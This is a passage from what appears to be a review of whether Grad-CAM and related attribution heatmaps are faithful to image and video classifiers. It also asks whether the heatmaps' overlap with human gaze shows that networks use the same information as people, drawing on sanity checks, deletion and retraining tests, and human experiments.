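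DenseNet121 matched people best, at 38% of the human ceiling. Networks more accurate than DenseNet121 tended to match people less. The most accurate, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of the images correctly but reached only 22% of the ceiling, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern with a second, smaller set of human maps.

They also scored the average ClickMe map, which has its highest values in the centre, against the map for each picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher. The attribution method could also explain part of the decline. Pixel gradients are often noisy, and if they are noisier in newer networks, agreement would fall even if the networks relied on the same areas. Repeating the test with Grad-CAM would help settle this.

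Fel and colleagues then showed that training could reverse the decline. They added a penalty for differences between the network's gradient map and the ClickMe map to the usual penalty for wrong answers. They compared the maps at several resolutions, so that both broad areas and fine details counted. For a vision transformer, agreement on new images rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling, and accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 gained a lot of agreement but very little accuracy.

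A network trained to produce human-like gradient maps could do so without changing how it recognises objects. To check, the researchers used pictures that revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels people considered important. They gave 199 people about half a second to say whether each picture contained an animal. As more of the picture became visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose in a more human-like pattern than the original's, although its training had not included this task. This is better evidence of a change in the network than the higher agreement score alone.

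*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* describes a 2026 attempt to make a vision transformer's attention more like human gaze, using the mouse-based maps from SALICON. The training changed only the self-attention weights, about a third of the network's parameters. It rewarded attention maps that resembled the human ones and penalised changes to the final class token. A control network went through the same training, but each picture was paired with the human map for a different picture.

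The trained network matched the human maps better than both the original and the control on all five scores. It also moved towards three human habits, though not all the way:

- **People and animals:** its preference for them over inanimate objects moved about 14% of the way from the original network's to people's, compared with 7% for the control.
- **Small objects:** the original network slightly favoured large objects, while people favoured small ones. Training closed about 43% of this gap, compared with 18% for the control.
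- **Concentration:** its attention maps remained far more spread out than the human maps, with only about a tenth of the gap closed.

Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary photographs, on photographs degraded by noise, blur or simulated weather, and on photographs of objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. More human-like attention therefore neither reduced the network's accuracy nor made it more robust. Both results were likely because the training penalised changes to the class token that determines the answer. The design also makes it unclear whether the network came to rely on different evidence or only redistributed its attention.

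The paper also reports a similar experiment on ResNet-50, with Grad-CAM in place of attention weights. Training the last block of layers to produce more human-like Grad-CAM maps instead lowered their correlation with the human maps from 0.39 to 0.11 and accuracy on ordinary photographs from 80.3% to 68.7%. The paper's explanation is that a convolutional network has no separate attention weights to adjust, so changing where it responds also damages what it has learned.

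Fel and colleagues succeeded with the same architecture, so this is unlikely to be a general rule. They trained the whole network with labelled images and pixel gradients, while the later experiment adjusted one block without labels. The later training was meant to raise agreement but lowered it, so the procedure itself probably failed. Lai and colleagues also found, in experiments with action classifiers, that training on gaze does not reliably improve accuracy.

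After such training, an agreement score partly measures how well the training worked. This is a particular problem if DeepGaze II is the standard, because it also learned from SALICON, and a classifier trained on the same maps could share DeepGaze II's errors.

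## Whether Grad-CAM is faithful to the network's decision

Grad-CAM's faithfulness depends mainly on what the network does after the layer that supplies the feature maps. In many common networks, Grad-CAM divides the class score exactly among that layer's cells. In others, it can show heat at a cell that lowered the score. Even an exact division does not establish which parts of the clip mattered, because each cell draws on a large region of the frame and on many frames.

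### When the heatmap adds up to the class score

Many convolutional networks average each feature map over all its positions, multiply each average by a weight for the class, and add the results to a constant called the bias. If $w^c_k$ is the weight of channel $k$ and $b^c$ is the bias, the class score is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}.$$

ResNets and DenseNets end in global average pooling followed by one linear layer, as do video networks such as R(2+1)D, which also average over time. In these networks, every cell of feature map $k$ has the same gradient, $w^c_k/Z$, so averaging the gradients loses no information. Before Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, its values add up to $y^c-b^c$, the class score minus its bias. The finished heatmap omits the negative values, but each remaining value is still proportional to its cell's contribution to the score.

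Other networks have a separate weight for each position, so the same activation can raise the score in one place and lower it in another. Suppose one channel has an activation of 4 at both the guitar and the stage, but a gradient of 3 at the guitar and −1 at the stage.

| | Guitar | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score | 12 | −4 |
| Grad-CAM, with an average gradient of 1 | 4 | 4 |

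Grad-CAM marks both places equally, although the stage counted against "playing guitar". Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed a method that skips the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

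In the example it gives 12 and −4. If a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps, the gradients are that layer's weights, so HiResCAM's products are the terms the network adds up to get the score. The proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. For networks that average each feature map before a single linear layer, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same heatmap.

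To measure the difference, Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet and a DenseNet so that the networks no longer averaged over positions. Grad-CAM's maps then differed from the true contributions for all 20 kinds of object in the test. Forty-two online workers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, workers called the Grad-CAM map larger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map larger in 14%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines on the altered ResNet, at 31.8% compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. A large, smooth patch over an object probably also resembles a blurred gaze map more closely, so Grad-CAM's error could raise its agreement with gaze.

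A map can add up to the score and still give credit to something that had no effect on it. Trędowicz and colleagues found this problem in VideoMamba, which normalises its summary of the clip before classifying it. Normalising removes the summary's overall size, so a token that only makes the summary larger does not change the score, but simply dividing the score among tokens would still give that token credit. They calculated that 32% to 44% of the direction such a division uses to assign credit had no effect on the score. Their method, READ, removes this part.

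### What a single cell covers

Draelos and Carin's guarantee applies to locations in the feature maps, not in the clip. Suppose a video network has two layers with kernels three frames deep. A cell in the first layer draws on 3 frames and a cell in the second on 5. If the network then merges neighbouring time steps in pairs, each new cell draws on 6 frames. Neighbouring cells are now two frames apart, so each further layer of the same kind adds 4 frames instead of 2. After two more layers, a cell draws on 14 frames, but the overlay shows its heat over only 2.

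The region of the input that affects a cell grows across the picture in the same way. A cell over the guitar may therefore contain information about the stage around it. Pixels near the middle of the region reach the cell by more routes and usually matter more, so the overlay is often a reasonable guide. In a transformer with attention over the whole clip, however, even in the first layer a token can take in information from any other token.

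The class score doesn't require a feature to stay at the location of the object it came from. If a network averages over positions, a channel with activations of (4, 0) produces the same score as one with (0, 4), but the heat moves from the guitar to the stage. A developer could add a layer to such a network that shifts every feature map sideways by one cell. All the heat would move, but the scores for every clip would stay the same, apart from the effect of values pushed off the edge. HiResCAM would show the same displaced heat.

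Attackers can also alter attribution maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites two papers that manipulated such maps, one by Ghorbani and colleagues and one by Kindermans and colleagues. Training can change maps too, without any intent to deceive. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, training moved a transformer's attention maps towards human ones without changing its accuracy.

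### Randomising the weights

A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing an image classifier's weights with random ones, in 17 steps from the output back to the input. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

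Grad-CAM passed both tests because its maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps to add fine detail, also failed. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces maps very similar to those of the methods that failed.

In a study of human attention, Langlois and colleagues found that guided backpropagation matched their combined human map much better than Grad-CAM did, but the better match may come largely from edges in the photographs.

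Grad-CAM passed, but on one measure of structural similarity its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. In the example with the guitar and the stage, different weights would change Grad-CAM's map, but the original map would still be wrong about the stage.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should not use the top-down randomisation test to rank methods. They prove that random noise gets an almost perfect score on the test's similarity measure, because two noisy maps never look alike. They also show that a network can keep much of its behaviour after losing some weights. When they randomised a late layer of a ResNet, the new class scores still correlated with the old ones, because connections that bypass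 the layer carried the signal forward. A faithful map of such a network should therefore change only a little when that layer is randomised.

The task can also distort the result, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). If every picture contains one object on a plain background, the heatmaps from trained and untrained networks may both highlight the object, and a good method will seem to fail the check.

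### Removing and restoring what the map highlights

Deletion and insertion tests change the image instead of the network. The deletion test records the class probability while removing pixels from hottest to coolest. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a low score means that the hottest pixels mattered. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the hottest pixels first, so a high score is better.

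*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a clear success for Grad-CAM on 200 photographs of hand signs.

| Order of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

Grad-CAM++ highlighted neat patches on the fingers, while Grad-CAM highlighted the whole hand and some of the surroundings. Grad-CAM's map was less tidy but did better on both tests, which suggests that the network used the whole hand.

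Grad-CAM does not always beat a random ordering of pixels. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves, Grad-CAM did better than random on insertion but worse on deletion. A likely reason is that disease marks cover much of a leaf, so removing one highlighted patch leaves evidence elsewhere, while removing scattered pixels damages the texture of the whole leaf. The paper describes insertion as more informative for such images. That is reasonable, but an analyst should choose the test before seeing the scores.

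Selvaraju and colleagues made a related check when they introduced Grad-CAM. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the change in the class score with the heat at each patch. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. On a network that answers questions about pictures, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.42. Grad-CAM was more faithful than guided backpropagation by this standard, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak.

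### The objection to edited images

Ordinary training doesn't include images with missing pixels, so a network's score may drop because the edited image is unlike the training images and not because the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with a constant colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images edited in the same way, accuracy recovered to 63.53%, so most of the original drop occurred because the edited images were unlike the training images.

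*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods also depends on the filling that replaces the removed pixels. When pixels are edited in random order, deletion and insertion produce the same kinds of half-edited image, so their scores should be nearly equal if they use the same filling. In the sign-language paper, the random-order scores were 0.211 for deletion and 0.605 for insertion, which suggests that the two tests used different fillings, although the paper describes a blurred one for both.

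One response is to average results over several fillings, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with black, mean-coloured and blurred ones. On a vision transformer, Grad-CAM scored 0.286 on deletion and 0.498 on insertion. A random order should produce nearly equal scores, so the gap of 0.212 is evidence that Grad-CAM's order was better than random.

Hooker and colleagues' own response was a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They removed the hottest pixels from every training and test image, trained new networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. The better the map, the more accuracy should fall. Several common methods did no better than a random choice of pixels, but Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

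Retraining has a different problem, because the new network can learn from evidence that the original ignored. If the original relied on the guitar's strings and the test removes them, the new network can use the guitar's body. Accuracy then stays high and a correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a large fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original network.

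*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that even a large fall in accuracy can mislead. For example, if pictures have two pixels and the correct label always equals the first, some networks may still use the second. A faithful map marks whichever pixel the network uses. A map that always marks the first pixel contains no information about the network, but it gets a better score because it always selects for removal the pixel that determines the label.

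The shape of the removed area also affects accuracy after retraining. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy if the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% if they formed a single random rectangle. Neither choice used any information about the original network. Blurring attribution maps also improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such distortions.

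Grad-CAM's maps are already coarse, so extra blurring had no consistent effect on them. That coarseness may explain some of their success on these tests. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM was among the best methods on ROAR with a dataset of small photographs. With smoothed maps, the paper's own method performed about as well as Grad-CAM. A patch of the same size and shape as Grad-CAM's, moved to another part of the image, would be a fairer control than random pixels.

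### What the impossibility theorems cover

Mathematical results set limits on what some attribution methods can show, whichever test researchers use. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image.
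- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

The theorems concern how the output changes when one feature changes slightly from its current value. Suppose two models each have a single feature, which is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. As the feature goes from 0 to 1, model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 2, and it keeps rising beyond that. Model B's output rises from 0 to 3 at the halfway point, falls to 2 when the feature reaches 1, and keeps falling. Completeness requires an attribution of 2 for both models, because both outputs are 2 higher at the input than at the baseline. The attribution is therefore the same even though a small increase in the feature would raise A's output and lower B's.

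Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour a user might want to tell apart. They make two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, with some of the baseline outside the range of interest, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. For any rule that relies only on the attribution,

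$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of ruling out one that is absent. No rule can guarantee better performance than a coin toss, which achieves 0.5 for both.

These theorems do not cover Grad-CAM, which has no baseline, scores cells of a feature map instead of pixels, and produces a final map that does not add up to a difference in output. The closest case is a network that averages over positions, where the map does add up before Grad-CAM removes negative values. But that network computes the score as a weighted sum of the feature maps, which is too simple for the theorem to apply. The weights let us calculate correctly how the score would change if a cell's activation changed, but not how that activation would change if the stage in the clip looked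 different.

Grad-CAM may still be unreliable even though the theorems do not cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested methods on trained networks, including simple gradients and others outside the theorems. On images, every method they tested was close to random guessing at predicting how a pixel affects the output. They recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature many times and recording what the model does.

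### Whether the maps help people

Defenders of Grad-CAM first cite its localisation results. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the warm areas of Grad-CAM maps for an image classifier. The combined error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% and 70.9% for two competing methods on the same network. The 56.5% includes the 30.4% of images that the network labelled wrongly. Among correctly labelled images, the box was wrong about 38% of the time. The network was trained only on image labels, not boxes, so Grad-CAM recovered real information about where objects were.

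Draelos and Carin object that localisation cannot measure faithfulness. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map highlights the tracks and gets a poor localisation score.

The original user studies have a different weakness. They used Guided Grad-CAM, a version that Adebayo and colleagues later found hardly changes when the network's weights are random. In one study, 43 online workers saw a map made for one of two objects in a photograph and had to name the object. They were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation. In another, workers picked out the more reliable of two classifiers. The classifiers had different architectures, so workers may have responded to the sharper detail that one architecture produces rather than to anything the classifier had learned.

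The network that distinguished doctors from nurses provides stronger evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful. After seeing its heatmaps, Selvaraju and colleagues corrected a gender imbalance in the training images, and the network's accuracy improved. However, they could have found the same imbalance by counting the men and women in the training set, and balancing the images might have improved accuracy even if the heatmaps were wrong.

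Maps can also hide a fault or suggest one that does not exist. In Draelos and Carin's examples from a network that finds abnormalities in chest scans, HiResCAM showed that the network used the lungs to detect lung problems, while Grad-CAM gave the impression that it used the heart and the body wall. A doctor who trusted the Grad-CAM map could have rejected a sound network. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could also trust a faulty network, because some methods produced maps that looked like legitimate explanations even when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

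Bilodeau and colleagues tested, without human users, whether a rule based on attributions could identify the pixels a network's output was sensitive to. A user would need to do this to notice that a network relies on a watermark. For image networks, the rule did about as well as guessing at every threshold. The test is severe because it concerns single pixels, while a person looking for a watermark needs only to notice a warm patch on the map. The result still shows that a map can look informative without helping users make the decision they want to make.

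### Recent benchmarks

New studies still use Grad-CAM as a standard comparison, but its rank varies with the network and the test. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, including convolutional networks and several kinds of transformer. When the target was a box around the object, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had the best localisation scores on convolutional networks and most transformers. They did poorly on transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention.

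Scoring the maps against the objects' exact outlines showed that much of this success came from an overly easy test. A box around a large object fills most of the picture, so the hottest point of almost any map falls inside it. On transformers in which every token can attend to every other, the two methods also gave unstable maps when the input changed slightly. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers.

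Faithfulness scores do not give a settled ranking of explanation methods either. One common score removes random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the network's output with the pixels' total heat. Nishankar and colleagues found that this score hardly separated good methods from bad ones. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten faithfulness measures and notes that different measures often conflict on the same explanation. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that the faithfulness of Grad-CAM and its relatives varies across networks and settings, though Score-CAM does better than most.

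Trędowicz and colleagues tested attribution methods on VideoMamba using three collections of clips. They removed and restored regions, whole frames, and regions within frames, and included a random map and a centre map as controls. The centre map is useful because a method can do well on deletion just by removing the middle of the frame, where the action usually is. But the study used Layer-CAM, which avoids the averaging that makes Grad-CAM unreliable in some networks, so its results don't show how faithful Grad-CAM is on the video classifiers that people usually compare with gaze.

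An analyst therefore has to test the particular network, which Bilodeau and colleagues' direct approach makes fairly simple. For the guitar clip, the analyst covers the strumming hand, the face and an equally large part of the stage in turn, moving each cover with its object, and repeats the test with the covered area filled in several different ways. If the heatmap is warm only on the hand, but covering the stage lowers the score for "playing guitar" far more than covering the hand does, the heatmap is wrong about this decision. Its agreement with gaze is then not evidence that the network relied on what viewers looked at.

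## Whether attending to the same place means using the same information

The argument from overlapping maps to the conclusion that a network perceives a clip as people do has four premises:

1. The attribution map shows what the network uses.
2. The predicted gaze map shows where people look.
3. People use what they look at.
4. If a network and a person use the same place, they use the same information there.

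Grad-CAM misrepresents some networks, and gaze models predict poorly on many action clips, so either map can be wrong. Even if both maps were accurate and matched, they would show only that the network relies on a place where people look. Concluding that people and the network use the same information also requires knowing what each takes from that place.

### A door opening and a door closing

Suppose a clip shows a hand pulling a door shut. Played backwards, it shows the door opening. Both versions contain exactly the same pixels, and only the order of the frames decides the label. Now suppose a network scores each frame separately and averages the results:

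$$y^c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s^c(x_t),$$

where $s^c(x_t)$ is the score of frame $x_t$ for class $c$. Reversing the clip changes the order of the terms but not their sum. The network therefore gives both versions the same label and must be wrong about one of them. Each frame also keeps the same Grad-CAM map, which may be warm on the hand and the moving edge of the door, where viewers look.

A gaze model that runs on each frame separately, such as DeepGaze IIE, also produces the same maps in both versions. The average agreement is the same, for example 0.6, whether the network is right or wrong, so the score cannot show whether the network distinguishes opening from closing.

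*Chirality in Action*, a 2025 dataset and test, uses real clips of people performing opposite actions, such as opening and closing doors or folding and unfolding cloth. It checks whether a simple linear rule can separate the two actions using a video model's internal representations of the clips. If the rule can't, heat on the door handle is poor evidence that the model recognises closing. The clips are separate recordings, so a model could also pass by using incidental differences, such as the position of the hand.

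People can also look at the same place and understand different things. Loschky, Larson and colleagues (2015), in *What Would Jaws Do?*, showed viewers a silent 12-second clip from a James Bond film in which a villain's parachute fails and the film cuts between his fall and a circus tent. Some viewers had first seen the preceding three minutes, and 40 of those 49 predicted that he would land on the tent, compared with 24 of the 49 who saw only the short clip. When the researchers recorded gaze under the same two conditions, viewers in both groups mostly looked at the same things at the same time, with only slight differences between the groups.

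The follow-up study *What is the role of the film viewer?* again found little effect of comprehension on gaze. It used a film that guides the eye less strongly than the first, whose fast editing may have left viewers little choice about where to look.

A single frame can also offer several kinds of information in one place. A network might recognise a guitar by its wood grain, while a viewer recognises its outline. Both would depend on the guitar's body, so a coarse Grad-CAM map would look the same either way. *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people favoured shape and image networks often favoured texture, though special training can make networks more like people. An analyst could test whether the network uses grain or outline by replacing the guitar's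 surface with a plain colour, then separately distorting the outline while keeping the surface, and comparing the changes in the class score.

### What people use without looking at it

Peripheral vision is blurred but good enough to detect large shapes, movement and the general type of scene, so a viewer looking at the door handle can still see the door swing.

Peripheral vision also affects where people look. Murlidaran and colleagues used a separate experiment to set the peripheral blur of their scene-describing agent. Twenty people described images after two or four fixations, and the researchers adjusted the blur until the agent's descriptions were about as accurate as theirs. Agents trained with much weaker or much stronger blur matched human fixations less well and looked less often at text and objects. Presumably, an agent that can read a sign from anywhere doesn't need to look directly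 at it, while one with very poor peripheral vision may not find it.

If people look mainly at what they cannot make out from the corner of the eye, a gaze map will leave out good evidence that they can see without looking straight at it, such as the court in a tennis video. People also look at things they don't use, like the boats in the lighthouse photographs.

High overlap between the heatmaps and predicted gaze suggests shared evidence only if people use what they look at. Taking low overlap as a sign of different evidence requires the even less likely assumption that people look at everything they use.

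### When the maps disagree

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues give three possible reasons for low agreement. The network may use unsuitable areas, the attribution method may misrepresent the network, or people may be wrong about which areas matter. The network may also be using the surroundings for good reason.

Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues give a clear example of a network that used the surroundings. The network correctly labelled a kitchen clip "put". When a crop removed 96% of the surrounding objects but kept most of the hand and the object being moved, the label changed to "close". Another crop kept 79% of the surrounding objects but only 3% of the moved object and 0.6% of the hand, and the label was still "put". A faithful heatmap of this network would probably match human gaze poorly. Whether relying on the surroundings is a fault depends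 on where people will use the network, since the surroundings may be a reliable clue in kitchens like those in the training clips and misleading elsewhere.

People also benefit from seeing an object's surroundings, even if they do not choose them as important. Müller and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Zijian Zhang and others in which people named a scene as its pieces appeared one by one. Participants needed fewer pieces when a network had chosen the order than when other people had. The people choosing the order had put the main object first, so the rest of the scene appeared later.

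Low agreement may also arise because the people had a different task from the network. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared Grad-CAM with the gaze of people who either named the object in a photograph or typed an explanation of why it had a given label. Grad-CAM matched gaze better in the explanation task. A person naming an object can stop once they have seen enough to be sure, while someone explaining the label has a reason to look at the other relevant parts. DeepGaze predicts the gaze of free viewers, who have neither task, so low agreement with it does not show that the heatmaps would also differ from the gaze of people asked to explain the label.

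### Overlap and faithfulness

Overlap and faithfulness can occur in any combination.

| | Faithful heatmap | Unfaithful heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **High overlap** | The network relies on the hand closing the door. The heatmap marks the hand, and viewers watch it. | The network relies on the stage. The heatmap marks the guitarist, and viewers watch the guitarist. |
| **Low overlap** | The network recognises tennis by the court. The heatmap marks the court, and viewers watch the players. | The network relies on the strumming hand. The heatmap marks the stage, and viewers watch the hand. |

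An agreement score can distinguish the rows but not the columns. In the top right cell, the overlay looks reassuring, but the network does not use information from the guitarist. In the bottom right cell, the network appears to rely on the background, but it uses information from the same place as the viewers. Even in the top left cell, the network may not detect which way the door is moving.

### Choosing a heatmap because it matches gaze

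Suppose a network recognises guitar clips by the stage, and an analyst compares maps from two attribution methods with predicted gaze. One map correctly marks the stage and has an agreement score of 0.1, while the other wrongly marks the guitarist and scores 0.6. If the analyst chooses the method with the higher score, they will miss the network's dependence on the stage. Choosing methods this way does the most harm when the network relies on something people don't look at, which is often the fault the analyst hopes to find.

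Liu and colleagues tuned an attribution method to match human gaze without changing the networks. The method has eight adjustable numbers, which control how much positive and negative values count and how much to smooth the map.

For two image classifiers, tuning the maps raised their correlation with gaze, to over 0.7 for gaze from the explanation task, but the tuned maps did slightly worse on most tests of faithfulness. The networks themselves did not change, so the better match to gaze is not evidence that they became more human-like.

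The results were better for two object detectors, which draw boxes around vehicles and people in driving scenes. Tuning improved both the match to gaze and faithfulness, except on the deletion test for one detector. For the detectors, the gaze came from people searching for vehicles. On most tests, their gaze maps already showed what the detectors relied on better than the standard attribution maps did, whereas for the classifiers, gaze maps had been worse than Grad-CAM.

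The difference makes sense because a detector, like a person searching for cars, has to locate each car, while a classifier only has to name what is in the picture and can use any clue. Matching gaze is therefore a reasonable way to improve a heatmap if other evidence shows that the network relies on what people look at, but the match itself cannot show this. Even for the detectors, a heatmap's match to gaze was a weak guide to its faithfulness on a particular image. The correlation between gaze match and insertion score was 0.09 for one detector and 0.18 for the other, and the correlation with the deletion score was close to zero.

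### The case for comparing with gaze

A faithful heatmap is of little use if nobody can interpret it, so Panda, Vilas and colleagues (2024) designed FovEx, an attribution method that imitates human vision. It blurs an image except for one round patch, then uses gradients to move the patch to where sharp detail most helps the network give the right label. It repeats this to produce a series of artificial fixations, places a soft round spot on each and adds the spots together.

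On a vision transformer, FovEx did better than Grad-CAM on most tests of faithfulness. With only the highlighted regions as input, the network's confidence fell by an average of 14.0% for FovEx and 40.1% for Grad-CAM. FovEx also scored slightly higher on insertion (0.840 against 0.818) but clearly worse on deletion (0.240 against 0.157, where lower is better). Panda and colleagues explain that FovEx looks for regions that are enough for the correct answer. Removing those regions may have little effect if the network can use others.

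They also compared the maps with gaze from free viewing of the MIT1003 photographs. FovEx's NSS was about three times Grad-CAM's (203% higher). They conclude that its explanations "enhance human interpretability", but their evidence is the match to gaze, not a test of whether people understood the network better. FovEx may also match gaze partly because its soft spots resemble the blurred fixations in a gaze map. The comparison did not correct for centre bias.

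A stronger argument is that comparing heatmaps with gaze reduces the work of looking for reliance on backgrounds. Suppose a network relies on the background in 100 of 1,000 clips. If 80 of these show low agreement, along with 180 of the other 900, an analyst can inspect 260 clips instead of 1,000 and find 80 of the 100 cases. Only 31% of the selected clips would be real cases, so each needs a further test.

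This use of gaze requires only a fairly faithful heatmap and a gaze map that usually covers the person or object involved in the action. It does not assume that people and networks use the same information from a place. A mask of the actor could replace the gaze map on many clips, but gaze may also cover a door handle or a falling cup. The screen would still miss the network that cannot tell opening from closing, because its heatmap is in the right place.

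### People and a network classify the same segments

Showing people and networks only part of a picture is a more direct way to compare what information they use. Müller and colleagues did this with the 60 photographs of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes from *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*. They covered each photograph with a black mask, leaving visible only the 5% ranked highest by one of four sources: people's deliberate gaze from that study, their drawn outlines from the same study, or a ResNet-152's Grad-CAM or XRAI maps.

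In the first experiment, 24 people saw a label, such as "desert", then a segment, and decided whether they matched. They made errors on 6.0% of gaze segments, 7.1% of drawn segments, 9.5% of Grad-CAM segments and 13.2% of XRAI segments. But the wrong labels were often easy to rule out, since even a small piece of desert looks nothing like an office. In the second experiment, another 24 people chose between more similar categories, such as lighthouse and windmill.

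In the third experiment, 32 people from the first two rated how well each segment represented its category, on a scale from 1 to 10. Segments that led to more errors mostly got lower ratings. For objects, Grad-CAM segments averaged 6.7 and gaze segments 9.4. For indoor scenes, Grad-CAM segments averaged 7.2 and XRAI segments 4.5.

The researchers then gave the same segments to the ResNet. Each table cell shows the share of correct answers from people in the second experiment, followed by the share of segments for which the network's top five categories included the correct one.

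| Source of segment | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 96.0% / 35% | 93.8% / 0% | 87.1% / 5% |
| Drawn outline | 95.8% / 80% | 91.0% / 0% | 89.6% / 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 85.0% / 30% | 94.0% / 0% | 85.0% / 15% |
| XRAI | 92.5% / 50% | 83.8% / 0% | 80.6% / 0% |

The gaze and drawn segments covered much the same areas, and people recognised objects equally well from both. The network recognised 16 of the 20 objects from drawn segments but only 7 from gaze segments. Müller and colleagues suggest that the network did worse with gaze segments because they often consisted of scattered blobs with sharp edges, which people could ignore.

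The percentages for people and the network are not directly comparable, because people judged one label and would be right half the time by guessing, while the network chose from 365 categories. The black mask also put the network at a disadvantage, since it was trained on whole pictures. It failed on every indoor segment, including those from its own Grad-CAM maps, although it had found enough information in the full pictures to classify them. With more than 30% of the picture visible, its top-five accuracy on XRAI segments of indoor scenes reached about 90%. A control with random segments of the same size would have helped show how much of the difficulty came from the mask.

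The drawn outlines also did better than Grad-CAM on the network that Grad-CAM was meant to explain. For objects, this suggests that Grad-CAM missed useful evidence by marking the lower part of lighthouses and windmills, and that its low overlap with people was partly due to the method itself.

### Cropping and scrambling video

Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues made a similar comparison using 36 short kitchen clips filmed from the actor's viewpoint. They made four smaller crops of each clip, one at each corner, then cropped those the same way for as long as at least half of the viewers could still name the action. More than 4,000 people took part, and each saw only one crop of any clip, so nobody could remember the answer from a larger version.

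When the researchers cropped the smallest recognisable pieces once more, people's accuracy fell by an average of 37 percentage points, but the network's confidence in the correct action hardly changed. People failed mainly when the object being handled was lost, while the network failed when the surroundings were lost along with colour, movement and other visual detail.

The contrast partly results from the design. The researchers chose pieces that people could recognise but could not recognise if they were any smaller, so people's recognition was guaranteed to fall steeply. The network's confidence was already low for many of these pieces, so it could not fall far. A fairer test would also find the smallest pieces the network can recognise, crop those further and show them to people.

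The team also cut each of the smallest recognisable clips into five blocks of frames and shuffled the blocks. For closing, people's accuracy fell by 32 points and the network's confidence by 4. For opening, they fell by 24 and 14 points. People seem to have relied much more than the network on the order of events, at least for closing. But order did affect the network's confidence more generally. Shuffling raised it in 60% of clips of washing, cutting and peeling, where one moment looks much like another, and in only 26% of clips of actions such as opening and pouring.

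Shuffling preserves movement within each block, so a network could still detect a door swinging shut for part of the clip. Freezing the picture removes the movement, while reversing the frame order keeps the movement but changes its direction. Mänttäri and colleagues tried both freezing and reversing the frames that mattered most to I3D's classification. These are I3D's scores for the original class in three of their example clips.

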